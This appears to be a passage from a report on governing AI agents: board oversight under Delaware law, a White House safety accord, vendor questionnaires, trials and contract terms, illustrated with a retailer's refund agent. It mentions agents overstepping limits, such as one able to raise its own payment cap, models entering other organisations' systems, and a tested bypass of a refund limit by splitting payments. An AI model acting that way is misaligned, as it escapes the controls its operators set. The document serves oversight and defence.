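No Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have since filed several suits elsewhere. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about liability insurance for directors and officers, describes one filed on 30 June in a federal court in Washington State against 14 Microsoft directors and officers. The shareholder alleges that they knowingly let the company infringe copyright in developing AI and made misleading statements about its AI strategy. Adobe's board faced a similar suit in April.

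Suits against the leaders of two more companies followed in California. One alleges that Apple's directors and executives knew the company was using copyrighted material to develop its AI (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In the other, a shareholder accuses the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of ignoring warnings about the company's use of creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). These suits concern training data, and none of them tests what directors must know about an agent that moves money or breaks into someone else's computer.

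Judging by the older cases, a court would probably leave a retailer's board to decide whether losing $20,000 a month to wrong refunds was a business risk worth taking. An agent that leaks consumers' addresses may break privacy law, which makes the board's duty more likely to apply, especially if directors have already heard about a similar leak. The nearest equivalent of Blue Bell is probably a model developer. Its models are its main product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's, and a model that enters other organisations' systems may break the law as well as do harm.

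Directors also have a personal interest in the answer, because insurance often pays for their legal defence. The D&O Diary reports that some insurers have written exclusions for AI-related claims, though strong competition between insurers currently makes these hard to impose. A board could reasonably ask whether its own policy has one.

### What a useful report contains

Law firms have begun to advise boards on AI, mainly with lawsuits in mind. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* recommends training based on the AI the company uses, and measuring risk as well as financial return. It also advises boards to keep minutes showing that directors discussed problems, asked questions and directed action. This advice is sensible, but a board could follow all of it while relying on a report too vague to support any decision.

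The table gives invented entries from a quarterly report to the retailer's board. Even if all the entries in the middle column were true, directors would learn very little from them.

| Item | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "We keep a register of AI tools" | Nine agents in use, of which three can move money or change records. Staff had set up two of the nine without approval |
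| Limits of authority | "Agents operate within approved limits" | The refund agent may pay $200 per conversation and $45,000 a day. Nobody raised either limit this quarter |
| Incidents | "No material incidents" | One group of accounts obtained $1,400 with false messages about a manager's approval. Staff noticed after 50 minutes |
| Test results | "Accuracy above 99.9 per cent" | Three wrong refunds in 3,600 live conversations sampled. The true number could be 86 a month, costing up to $17,200 |
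| Unresolved findings | "Remediation is on track" | The agent's logs omit the model version. Open for 140 days, with two missed deadlines |
| Reliance on suppliers | "Key suppliers are under review" | All three agents that can move money or change records use one developer's model. Staff have not tested a replacement |

An inventory can easily miss AI tools that staff start using without telling anyone. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) begins with a team that used an AI tool to draft a chief executive's answers for a call with investors. Nobody checked the draft thoroughly, and it misdescribed the company's compliance with disclosure rules. A board that asked only about approved projects might not have learned of the tool. The inventory should also separate agents by what they can do, since one agent with access to the payment system may deserve more of a director's time than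 50 that summarise meetings.

The figures on limits and payments should come from the payment system, and a board should not accept an agent's own summary of what it paid as evidence that it kept to its limit. Allen let directors presume that employees are honest, but he was writing about people. The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that leading models often break clear rules.

For each incident, directors need to know when it happened, when staff discovered it and when the company told those affected. As in the Medicare breach, these dates show whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to disclose it. A board that knew only the total delay might fix the wrong problem. The report should also include incidents that cost the company nothing, such as the one in which the courier lost work over a false accusation of theft.

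Test results need to state the version tested, the date, and how high the true error rate could be. Even with only three wrong refunds in 3,600, the retailer would be just $2,800 below the board's limit if the true rate is at the high end of the estimate. A director could cite that $2,800 margin to refuse a request to raise the agent's limit to $300.

Unresolved findings may be the most valuable item, because Boeing's reports show how a board can hear about the same defect for years. Management may accurately report every quarter that it is working on a problem, but directors have a reason to stop accepting that answer if they can see how long the problem has been open and how many deadlines have been missed. If a finding stays open too long, the board can require a named executive either to accept the risk in writing or to limit what the agent may do until someone fixes the problem.

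A rehearsal makes it easier to judge how much a company relies on its suppliers. Morrison Foerster suggests exercises in which staff respond to an imagined crisis, such as a data leak or the failure of a supplier. The retailer could rehearse a day without the model. Staff would have to handle about 1,333 conversations, which at five minutes each would take 111 hours, or a full working day for about 14 people. If only four people at the retailer know how to issue refunds, it depends on the model developer more than you would expect from its contract with the seller.

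A quarterly report does little to help the board if its only author is the executive who wants the agent to succeed. Directors can ask internal audit to check a few entries each quarter, chosen without notice, and to report the results directly to the board. They can also list events that managers must report immediately, such as an agent entering another organisation's system, because the next quarterly report could be three months away.

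### What one faulty update could cost

The retailer's board set a monthly tolerance for wrong refunds, but a faulty update could exceed it within a day. If the agent wrongly paid the full $200 in all 1,333 of a day's conversations, the retailer would lose about $267,000, more than 13 times what the board will tolerate in a month. At that pace, the agent would use up the month's allowance of 100 wrong refunds in under two hours. A board that meets quarterly can't respond that quickly, so it has to decide in advance who may stop the agent and what will stop it when nobody is monitoring it.

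A cap on total daily payments is the simplest protection. The agent normally makes about 800 refunds a day, which comes to about $32,000 if an ordinary refund averages $40. A cap of $45,000 leaves some room for busy days and cuts the most the agent could pay out in a day from $267,000 to $45,000. This is still more than double the month's tolerance. The directors could accept that, or choose a lower cap and make more honest consumers wait for their money. They could also pay for someone to watch the hourly totals.

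A smaller fault would stay under the cap. Suppose the update makes the agent refund every late return, although the retailer's policy is to refuse them. Late returns make up 10 per cent of conversations, or about 133 a day. At $40 each, the agent would waste about $5,300 a day, and total payments would rise to about $37,000 a day. The loss would pass $20,000 on the fourth day, but the weekly test of 300 borderline requests might not run until the seventh.

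Running the same test every day would limit the loss from such a fault to about a day's worth. The retailer has already agreed the right answers, so the extra runs should cost little. A director with no technical knowledge could have prompted this change by asking how much the company might lose between tests.

### How many boards do this

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many directors ask such questions. The consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, a network for company directors, found that 26 per cent of the boards they surveyed discuss AI at every meeting. Those discussions may have little to do with risk, since a board could talk each time about how AI will cut costs and never ask about an agent's mistakes. The figure also leaves out boards that discuss AI only twice a year but study a detailed report when they do.

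ISS STOXX, which sells governance research to investors, found that 8 per cent of 3,048 companies disclosed board oversight of AI. This figure doesn't show how many boards oversee AI, because some may do so without disclosing it. A company may leave AI to an audit or risk committee whose published duties never mention the subject, or it may have legal reasons for saying little. In the Microsoft suit, the shareholder alleges that directors received regular reports on AI strategy and argues that they therefore share the blame for it.

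The shareholders in Boeing's case filled their 95 pages from reports written for directors, which shows how much can happen out of public view. Disclosure is also weak evidence of oversight, because a company can publish a sentence about its board's responsibility for AI without changing what directors read. An investor could ask how many agents can spend money without approval, and when the board last saw a list of them.

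### Boards of model developers

The retailer's board can switch off its agent, whereas a model developer's board oversees models that thousands of other companies use. The developer's directors can demand internal findings that no customer will see. They also face a sharper conflict between caution and profit, because delaying a model may cost the developer far more than a month of wrong refunds would cost the retailer.

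The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is meant to give these boards a specific job. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. In the first three, a company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. The fourth is an independent committee of the board. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee receives reports from the auditors and from "the teams operating the controls", and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

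On paper, the Accord goes further than Delaware law. It has the people who run the controls report to directors, whereas the warnings at Blue Bell allegedly stopped with management. An Accord committee is also supposed to make sure the problem is fixed, while Delaware judges let a board choose how to respond to most bad news.

The September text had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

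| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

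The last commitment is the weakest. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement in which the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the committee meet.

The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would leave it 31 days before the committee's target date, less than the six weeks Transluce has for its limited pilot at OpenAI. A committee could therefore meet on time with no audit to read, and the minimum standards are due only that day. OpenAI, which named its outside assessors in November, may have more to show its directors.

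Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. An article in the National Law Review makes a fuller case for it. Banks and public companies have long combined internal controls with outside testing and board oversight, because managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. A rule that requires effective controls may also last longer than a rule about how to build a model, because the technology changes quickly. A board committee also lets safety staff raise concerns above executives who want to release a model before its risks are resolved.

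The first objection to the Accord is that it is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that no law requires compliance, no agency supervises it and no penalty follows a breach. The companies need not publish their audits, and the text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If an auditor reported that a new model sometimes breaks into outside systems, the committee could delay the release or accept a promise to fix the fault later, and the public might never learn which it chose.

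The committee's independence depends on its members' past and personal ties as well as their current jobs. In the Blue Bell case, Strine doubted that one director, W.J. Rankin, could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981 and later promoted him to chief financial officer, and the family led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. Because Rankin had retired as an executive, he might have seemed independent to anyone who checked only the current staff list. A developer's founders could have similar ties to directors through old jobs, investments or friendship, so a bare statement that the committee is independent is not enough.

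The Accord's coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A retailer whose agent runs on another company's model gets nothing from these commitments.

Still, a voluntary committee could have legal effects its members did not intend. Under the Boeing ruling, a warning counts against directors only if they saw it and it plainly called for action. An auditor who tells a committee that the company's model has illegally entered other organisations' systems has given such a warning. If the directors did nothing and the model did it again, shareholders would have a stronger *Caremark* claim than if only the engineers had seen the finding. This might make some directors reluctant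 to receive blunt reports, but refusing to hear about a company's central risk is close to what Blue Bell's shareholder accused its board of doing.

The Accord's signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, a customer can ask a developer whether the committee has met, whether it had an outside audit to consider, and how many of the findings are still open.

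## How procurement teams screen sellers

If a board tolerates up to $20,000 a month in wrong refunds, the procurement team has to find an AI agent that can stay within that limit. The team usually sorts the purchase by risk, sends the seller a questionnaire, reviews documents, arranges a trial, and then approves or refuses the purchase. A trial takes far more staff time than a questionnaire, so the team has good reason to reject unsuitable sellers early. Most of the evidence below comes from governments and universities, which often publish their forms and sometimes let researchers interview their staff.

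### Sorting purchases by risk

Many public bodies sort purchases by price. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. In many of these cities, staff could buy anything below a certain price with a government card, without inviting competing offers and sometimes without the IT department knowing. A procurement director said the thresholds were meant to "triage risk" by dollar value. Free chatbots and cheap subscriptions fell below the thresholds and often were not reviewed, although one city reviewed even donated software.

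An agent's price is a poor guide to its risk. The refund agent might cost the retailer $800 a month but could pay out up to $8 million in that time. The team would do better to sort agents by what they can do, who can send them text, and how easily staff can undo their mistakes. An agent that drafts product descriptions might then need only a short check, while the refund agent would go through every stage.

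Virginia's state agencies decide whether to use AI for a job before procurement begins, by assessing the business case and the legal and ethical questions. They then assess particular sellers using the state's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*. This order is sensible because a team that has just watched an impressive demonstration may find it harder to ask whether it needs the product.

Sellers can also add AI to products a buyer already has. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide for US government buyers of cloud products, warns that they often do this through routine updates. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that AI features had appeared in software they already used, and that they struggled to switch them off. The American Civil Liberties Union requires a seller to complete its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) only if nobody can fully disable the product's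 generative AI. A retailer that copied this rule would save work, but it would have to check after each update that the features were still off.

### Conditions, scores and requests for information

A procurement team can treat a seller's answer as a pass-or-fail condition, so that a wrong answer disqualifies the seller however good the rest of the offer is. It can score the answer and add it to other scores, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Or it can request the answer for information, in which case the answer affects the decision only if someone acts on it.

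Scoring can hide a serious fault. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, evaluators gave each seller between 1 and 15 points on several criteria, then met to choose three sellers for live demonstrations. Suppose the retailer does the same with five criteria:

| Criterion | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 14 | 11 |
| Ease of use | 14 | 11 |
| Support | 13 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 14 | 11 |
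| Payment limits | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 57 | 55 |

Seller A wins by two points, even though its agent can raise its own payment cap, which is why it scored 2 on payment limits. If the retailer makes a fixed cap a pass-or-fail condition, it will reject Seller A before adding up the scores. But a retailer with 30 such conditions may find that no seller qualifies, and then start making exceptions.

Universities can combine scoring with non-negotiable requirements in the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a shared questionnaire for their technology suppliers. According to *HECVAT 4* (2025), an announcement from the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, a university can choose which categories count towards the score, mark items as "non-negotiable" and see those items together on a separate tab.

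That tab matters because the total score gives buyers so little information. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* reports scores of 89, 92 and 83 per cent for the education product Socrative on three versions of the evaluation, which the HECVAT workbook calculated from the seller's own answers. A university cannot tell from "89 per cent" whether the missing points concern a minor policy or something it would refuse to accept.

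A pass-or-fail condition also needs a good test. Virginia prohibits agencies from using an unexplainable AI system to make decisions, and its form lists natural-language explanations among the methods a seller might offer. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for refusing a refund even if that explanation doesn't describe the real cause. A more useful condition for the retailer would require the agent's log to record which rule it applied and which message it was answering.

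### Specifying human oversight

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public bodies often leave sellers to decide how people will supervise an AI system. They want buyers to specify this in the tender, the document that invites offers. Their scheme covers explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, records, and changes in the system's behaviour. A buyer can turn each into a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing offers, or an acceptance condition to check before the system goes live.

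A public body buying a system to handle casework might require that staff can override every AI recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. It could then score sellers on how easy the override is to use. Before accepting the system, it could ask its own caseworkers to try the override on realistic cases. This trial may be the most valuable check, because Abbasi and colleagues warn that a confusing screen or a lack of time can make an override useless in practice.

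Their scheme is a proposal, and they leave testing it to future work. The casework example is also a better fit for a system that makes recommendations than for an agent that acts. The retailer should require a person's approval before the refund agent makes larger payments.

### Questions about agents

Shared questionnaires spare sellers from completing a different form for every customer. A seller needs to complete HECVAT, a security questionnaire for university suppliers, only once a year and can send the same copy to any university. The University of Massachusetts system encourages AI suppliers to have a completed copy ready before procurement begins. Because the model behind a product may change during the year, a buyer should ask for the date of the answers and a list of what has changed since.

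The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is meant for all kinds of AI systems. It gives sellers space to justify their answers and supply evidence. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A seller could truthfully answer yes even if its agent makes payments to anyone who sounds upset, so the evidence will usually be more useful than the answer.

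Some published questions deal more directly with what an agent can do. HECVAT has a section on large language models, and the commercial site HECVAT Pro paraphrases one of its questions in *Default AI Permission Restrictions*. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is meant for organisations checking their own agents, but a buyer can use its questions too. The table gives examples, with ways the retailer might use the answers.

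| Question | Source | Possible use by the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| "Does it require human confirmation before consequential actions?" | GovRAMP | Refuse an agent that can pay more than $200 without approval |
| "Can we stay on a model version or delay updates?" | GovRAMP | If not, repeat the refund tests after every update |
| "Do administrators get audit logs and visibility when AI is used?" | GovRAMP | Ask for the complete log of one disputed refund |
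| Does the agent have its own identity, with access only to what it needs? (paraphrased) | Google | Refuse an agent that has to borrow an employee's login |
| Does the AI start with minimal permissions and gain more only when necessary? (paraphrased) | HECVAT Pro | Ask for the default permissions and remove any that refunds do not require |

A seller could answer most of these questions with a single word. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) discourages this by printing a weak and a strong sample answer under each question. For the question on correcting errors, the weak answer is that users can ignore bad output and write the text themselves. The strong answer is that users can flag a response for the IT team to review, and that the system pauses automatically if the error rate exceeds 5 per cent in a week.

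A specific answer can still be unacceptable. The retailer's agent handles about 9,300 conversations a week, so a 5 per cent threshold would allow about 467 mistakes before the agent stopped, far more than the board tolerates in a month. The team therefore has to check that the seller has supplied each figure and compare it with the retailer's own limits.

Another weakness of Purdue University's strong answer on safety testing is that it doesn't report a retest after the fix. Staff tried ten times to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries, succeeded twice, and changed the chatbot's instructions before release. Even if ten new attempts had all failed, the upper limit on the true success rate for attempts of that kind would still be about 26 per cent.

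### What 39 sellers disclosed

Someone has to judge whether the answers and documents that sellers send contain anything useful. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for sellers. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments, and more than 300 public organisations and hundreds of sellers have used it. The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of sellers' FactSheets, which it reviews mainly for completeness.

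The researchers analysed 39 FactSheets that sellers had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people who worked for sellers and ten who worked for public bodies. They scored the FactSheets using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. The rubric covers intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information, and 3 means specific and substantial information.

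They matched each topic to the FactSheet questions most likely to produce relevant answers. For evaluation, these were the questions about performance and independent testing. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Their examples show how little a seller had to disclose to score 2:

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | "High accuracy" in internal tests, with no figure |
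| 2 | Information that government customers had published on their websites | Precision of 79.5 per cent against a target of 90, with no test method |
| 3 | A random sample of users' text from free accounts, with identifying details removed | No FactSheet scored 3 |

Sellers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score of 3. On training data, seven scored 3, ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

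Some sellers answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time needed to write a report. This does not show how many of the reports were wrong. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers had little basis for comparing sellers' accuracy.

The scores measure disclosure, so a seller that had tested its product thoroughly but kept the results private would still score 1. Another team might have matched the questions to the rubric differently and reached somewhat different totals. But finding no performance results in 21 FactSheets required little interpretation.

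The study covers AI sold to local governments, such as chatbots for residents and permit-review tools, rather than agents in particular. The sellers it covers had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and sellers who avoid such schemes may well disclose less.

### Why sellers say so little

Many sellers treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, because the public registry might give a customer its first look at their product. One seller wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encouraged this. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, one public-sector finance specialist cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not about the programming.

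Sellers also worried that competitors might obtain anything they wrote, because US public records laws let people request many of the documents that governments hold. Sellers particularly wanted to protect their instructions to the model and their methods of adapting it. Small companies without legal departments felt this risk most.

Other sellers had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. This explains missing answers about training data better than missing answers about performance. The seller of a refund agent can count wrong refunds in a test without knowing how the developer trained the model.

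Public records laws generally do not apply to the retailer's files, and the retailer can sign a confidentiality agreement, so a seller has less excuse for withholding test results from it than from a city.

When sellers' answers lacked detail, public bodies often used SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as shortcuts, though neither provides an error rate that a seller has left out. GovRAMP suggests asking for existing documents, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a GovAI template, instead of or alongside another questionnaire. A retailer that collected only the certificate and the template could finish its document review without seeing any test results.

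The Commonwealth of Virginia's form makes unchecked seller claims harder to overlook. For each of six kinds of security test, including prompt injection, it has separate columns for whether the seller ran the test, supplied the results and fixed the problems, and whether anyone reviewed the results. For accuracy, staff can tick a box that reads "relying on vendor claims". Ticking that box may lead an official to question whether to approve the purchase.

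### FactSheets as the start of a dialogue

Kuehnert and colleagues still defend the FactSheet, arguing that it works best as the start of a dialogue in which the buyer uses vague answers to ask better questions. For example, one seller wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review, and a buyer could then ask what the reviewers do. A public employee recalled a seller who gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers advise governments to also use audits, pilots and the experience of other buyers, and advise the Coalition not to certify quality from FactSheets alone.

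This defence is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of the FactSheets' shortcomings. The researchers scored what 39 sellers wrote, but relied mainly on interviews to learn what happened afterwards, and did not measure how often a later conversation produced the missing test results. They also partnered with the Coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which gave them unusual access and perhaps some sympathy for its work.

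Dialogue with sellers also requires buyers who can judge the answers. One city's privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked sellers for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but had no way to tell whether the reported value was good. In another case, a team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information. Sellers often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer, and some would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group.

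These interviews show how purchases can go wrong but not how often they do. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, spoke to no sellers, and finished in June 2024, when several cities were only beginning to change their rules. Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not fully independent. Still, Jennifer's difficulty is easy to recognise, and it came less from the mathematics than from having no threshold. The retailer's team can judge an error rate because its board has already set a limit.

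### Rewriting one question

Sellers often answer questions about oversight with "human in the loop". Purdue University tells them to back the phrase with a specific role, control or piece of evidence. In its example of a strong answer, an AI drafts an email, but the "Send" button stays disabled until an employee edits the text and ticks a box marked "Reviewed". Supervisors audit 10 per cent of the sent emails each month. The invented example below applies the same approach to the refund agent.

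| | Weak version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is there human oversight of the agent?" | "Above what amount must a person approve a refund? What enforces the limit, and who can change it? What happens if nobody responds? How often did your testers get past the limit? Give the version, date and number of attempts." |
| Answer | "Yes. We keep a human in the loop at all times." | "Above $200 per order. Your payment system enforces the limit, and only your finance manager can change it. If nobody responds, the refund stays unpaid and the consumer is told after 24 hours. On 3 November we made 600 attempts to get past the limit on version 4.2. Eleven succeeded, all by splitting a refund into smaller payments. The limit now applies to the total paid on an order. None of 600 new attempts succeeded." |

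The retailer cannot act on the weak answer, even if it is true. With the rewritten answer, the team can make the $200 limit a pass-or-fail condition and score the seller on how long consumers wait for approval. It can repeat the split-payment attack during the trial and try a variation, such as spreading one refund across two orders. It may also notice that the finance manager needs a deputy during holidays.

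The 11 failures should count in the seller's favour if the repair works, because they give the retailer a specific weakness to check. If a team deducts points for every admitted failure, the next seller has a reason to leave failures out.

### Running a trial

The rewritten answer is still the seller's own account, so the retailer needs to see the agent work. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a seller's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. The retailer should ask for a short trial under a separate agreement before committing to a longer one.

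The trial can begin with the 1,200 test requests based on the retailer's own policy. The agent could then run for two weeks alongside the staff who now handle refunds. It would decide each case but could not pay refunds, and staff would deal with consumers as usual. At 40,000 conversations a month, this would produce about 18,700 pairs of agent and staff decisions.

Staff would not have to read every case. If they and the agent disagreed in 3 per cent of cases, one person could review the roughly 560 disagreements in about 19 hours, at two minutes each. Some would be the staff's mistakes. The team should also read a random sample of the cases where they agreed, since both could be wrong. This trial can't show how consumers would respond to the agent's own messages.

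The human approvers need a test as well. The team could hide five refunds that policy forbids among 100 approval requests and have staff review all 100 as quickly as they would on a busy afternoon. If staff approve four of the five, the approval step offers little protection, however well the seller built it.

The team should set the pass marks before the trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend. It should also limit what the agent can access and set an end date for that access. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an agent that received a broad credential during a two-week pilot. The agent stayed in place after the pilot and nobody narrowed the credential, so the agent could still read the entire customer table, though it needed only one kind of lookup.

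### Approving or refusing

The Commonwealth of Virginia's form ends by asking agencies to approve the seller, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Conditional approval is useful when a fault is small and the seller can fix it. It is risky when the conditions have no deadline, because the seller is no longer under pressure to fix the fault once the agent is in use. The retailer might approve the agent with a $50 limit and raise the limit to $200 only after the seller adds the model version to its logs. The seller then has a reason to finish the work, and the retailer has less to lose in the meantime.

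Reviewers also need the power to refuse a purchase. In another city that Johnson and colleagues studied, an official with the pseudonym Rebecca asked a seller for basic information about its model's performance. The seller replied that it was "proprietary". City policy required AI review and treated that answer as unacceptable, so Rebecca refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the sellers had not met the city's standards.

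Refusing is harder when an organisation already depends on the seller. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not remove AI features from software they needed every day. The retailer can avoid some of this pressure by keeping a second seller under consideration until the trial ends. It will have the most bargaining power just before it signs, so that is the time to get the seller's most important answers written into the contract.

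## What customers secure by contract

When the retailer is ready to sign, it has results from tests and a trial, and written answers about the refund agent, all of which describe the agent as it was before the purchase. Some of this evidence will be out of date within months, and the seller has less reason to supply more once the retailer is paying. A contract can oblige the seller to keep supplying evidence for as long as the agent is in use.

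### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Suppose the model developer and the seller together make about four changes a year, at unpredictable times, that affect how the agent decides refunds. The chance that the retailer is still using the version it tested is 37 per cent after three months, 14 per cent after six months and 2 per cent after a year. Some changes will improve the agent, but the retailer can't know which without testing it again.

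Evidence can also become outdated while the agent stays the same. The retailer might extend its return deadline from 30 days to 60 over Christmas, making tests based on the old policy inapplicable. An attacker might post a message online that successfully manipulates the agent. The seller might let its certificate lapse or sell the business to a company with weaker controls. A seller can warn the retailer about a new owner, but it has no way of knowing about the Christmas policy. So the retailer needs the right to be notified of changes by the seller and the right to run its own tests on the live version.

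The table lists terms the retailer could ask for, and reasons a seller might give for refusing.

| Term | What the retailer could ask for | Why a seller might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of a new model, new instructions or new tools, with the old version still running for comparison | The model developer may give the seller less warning than that |
| Incident notice | A report within 72 hours, including incidents at other customers that involve the same fault | Early facts are often wrong, and other customers expect confidentiality |
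| Logs | A full record of each refund, which the retailer may keep | Logs are costly to store and can reveal the seller's instructions to the model |
| Audit rights | Access to records and staff once a year and after a serious incident | Every other customer could demand the same |
| Renewed tests | The same 1,200 requests after every change, with a result for each | A bad result gives the retailer grounds to leave |
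| Warranty | A promise that wrong refunds stay below an agreed rate | Errors depend partly on the retailer's own policy and data |
| Liability | Compensation for wrong refunds | Losses could be many times the seller's fee |
| Exit | An export of the retailer's data, proof of deletion, and no penalty for leaving after a failed test | The seller loses income and has to build the export |

Some of these disagreements are fairly easy to solve. A seller with 300 customers can't host 300 audits a year, but it could pay for one independent audit that all of them may read, and let the retailer send its own auditor only after a serious incident. The retailer gives up little, since it was unlikely to send auditors every year to a supplier that charges $800 a month.

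A warranty is harder to write, because a seller will not promise that its agent never makes a mistake. The seller might instead promise to keep wrong refunds at or below 0.1 per cent of conversations, and accept that five or more wrong refunds in the retailer's monthly sample of 1,200 conversations count as a breach. If the agent's true error rate is 0.1 per cent, the seller would breach by chance only about once in 130 months. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the sample would show a breach in about 71 per cent of months. Both sides would have to agree beforehand what counts as a wrong refund, preferably using the retailer's written policy.

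Compensation will probably cover only a small part of a serious loss. Many software contracts limit the seller's liability to roughly a year's fees, which here would be $9,600. An update that made the agent refund every late return would cost the retailer about $5,300 a day, so its losses would exceed that limit in less than two days. However, a seller charging $9,600 a year cannot sensibly accept unlimited liability for an agent that could pay out $8 million a month. The retailer might ask for a higher limit only for failures the seller fully controls, such as an agent that can raise its own payment cap. For everything else, a cap on daily payments and the right to stop using the agent at once protect the retailer better.

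### When the GSA clause applies

Companies rarely publish their contracts with sellers of AI agents, so the best examples come from governments. The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys for federal agencies and runs contracts that many of them share. On 28 September 2026 it issued clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which took effect on 19 October.

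GSA adopted the clause as a *class deviation*, an approved departure from its purchasing regulation. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after public comment, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Officials must include it in new purchases within its scope and may add it to existing contracts. Koses (2026) tells officials to give "appropriate consideration", which means offering the seller something in return, when they add new terms to a signed contract. This instruction appears in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, an earlier version of the memo behind the change. Since even the US government may have to give something in return for terms it adds later, a retailer should settle its terms before signing.

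According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies if the government is buying a large language model (LLM), or a product in which one is a material feature, and if government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An agency that buys an agent to answer letters from the public would normally meet both conditions. A contractor that uses a coding agent in its own back office normally would not, and neither would the seller of a product in which the model is incidental. In those cases the clause is automatically removed from the contract unless the official in charge decides otherwise.

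This scope is sensible for protecting data but doesn't address other risks. If a contractor's internal agent gets an engineering calculation wrong, the agency may receive the faulty result without any of the clause's notices or records. Legal 500 points out that other rules on handling government information still apply, but those rules don't cover how well an agent works.

### Notices and the clocks that start them

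The clause sets different deadlines for different kinds of news.

| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The seller plans a material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model developer announces that it will retire a model | Five business days after the announcement |
| A material change significantly weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | Seven days |
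| The seller learns that it has materially violated the clause | 72 hours |
| The seller discovers a security incident that may affect government data | As soon as possible and within 72 hours, then daily updates until it is resolved |

Advance warning of a planned change is the most useful of these to a customer that has tests ready. The retailer could run its 1,200 requests on the new model and check the answers within 30 days. It could then lower the refund limit or refuse the new version before any consumer used it.

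A notice that arrives seven days after a change protects the retailer much less. At $5,300 a day, the late-return fault would cost about $37,000 in a week, nearly twice what the retailer's board tolerates in a month. The seller also has to spot the fault and judge it material before sending a notice, and it might not consider a slightly more generous agent a material change. The retailer could avoid that dispute by defining a material change through its own test, for example as any update that alters more than three answers in its set of 300 borderline requests.

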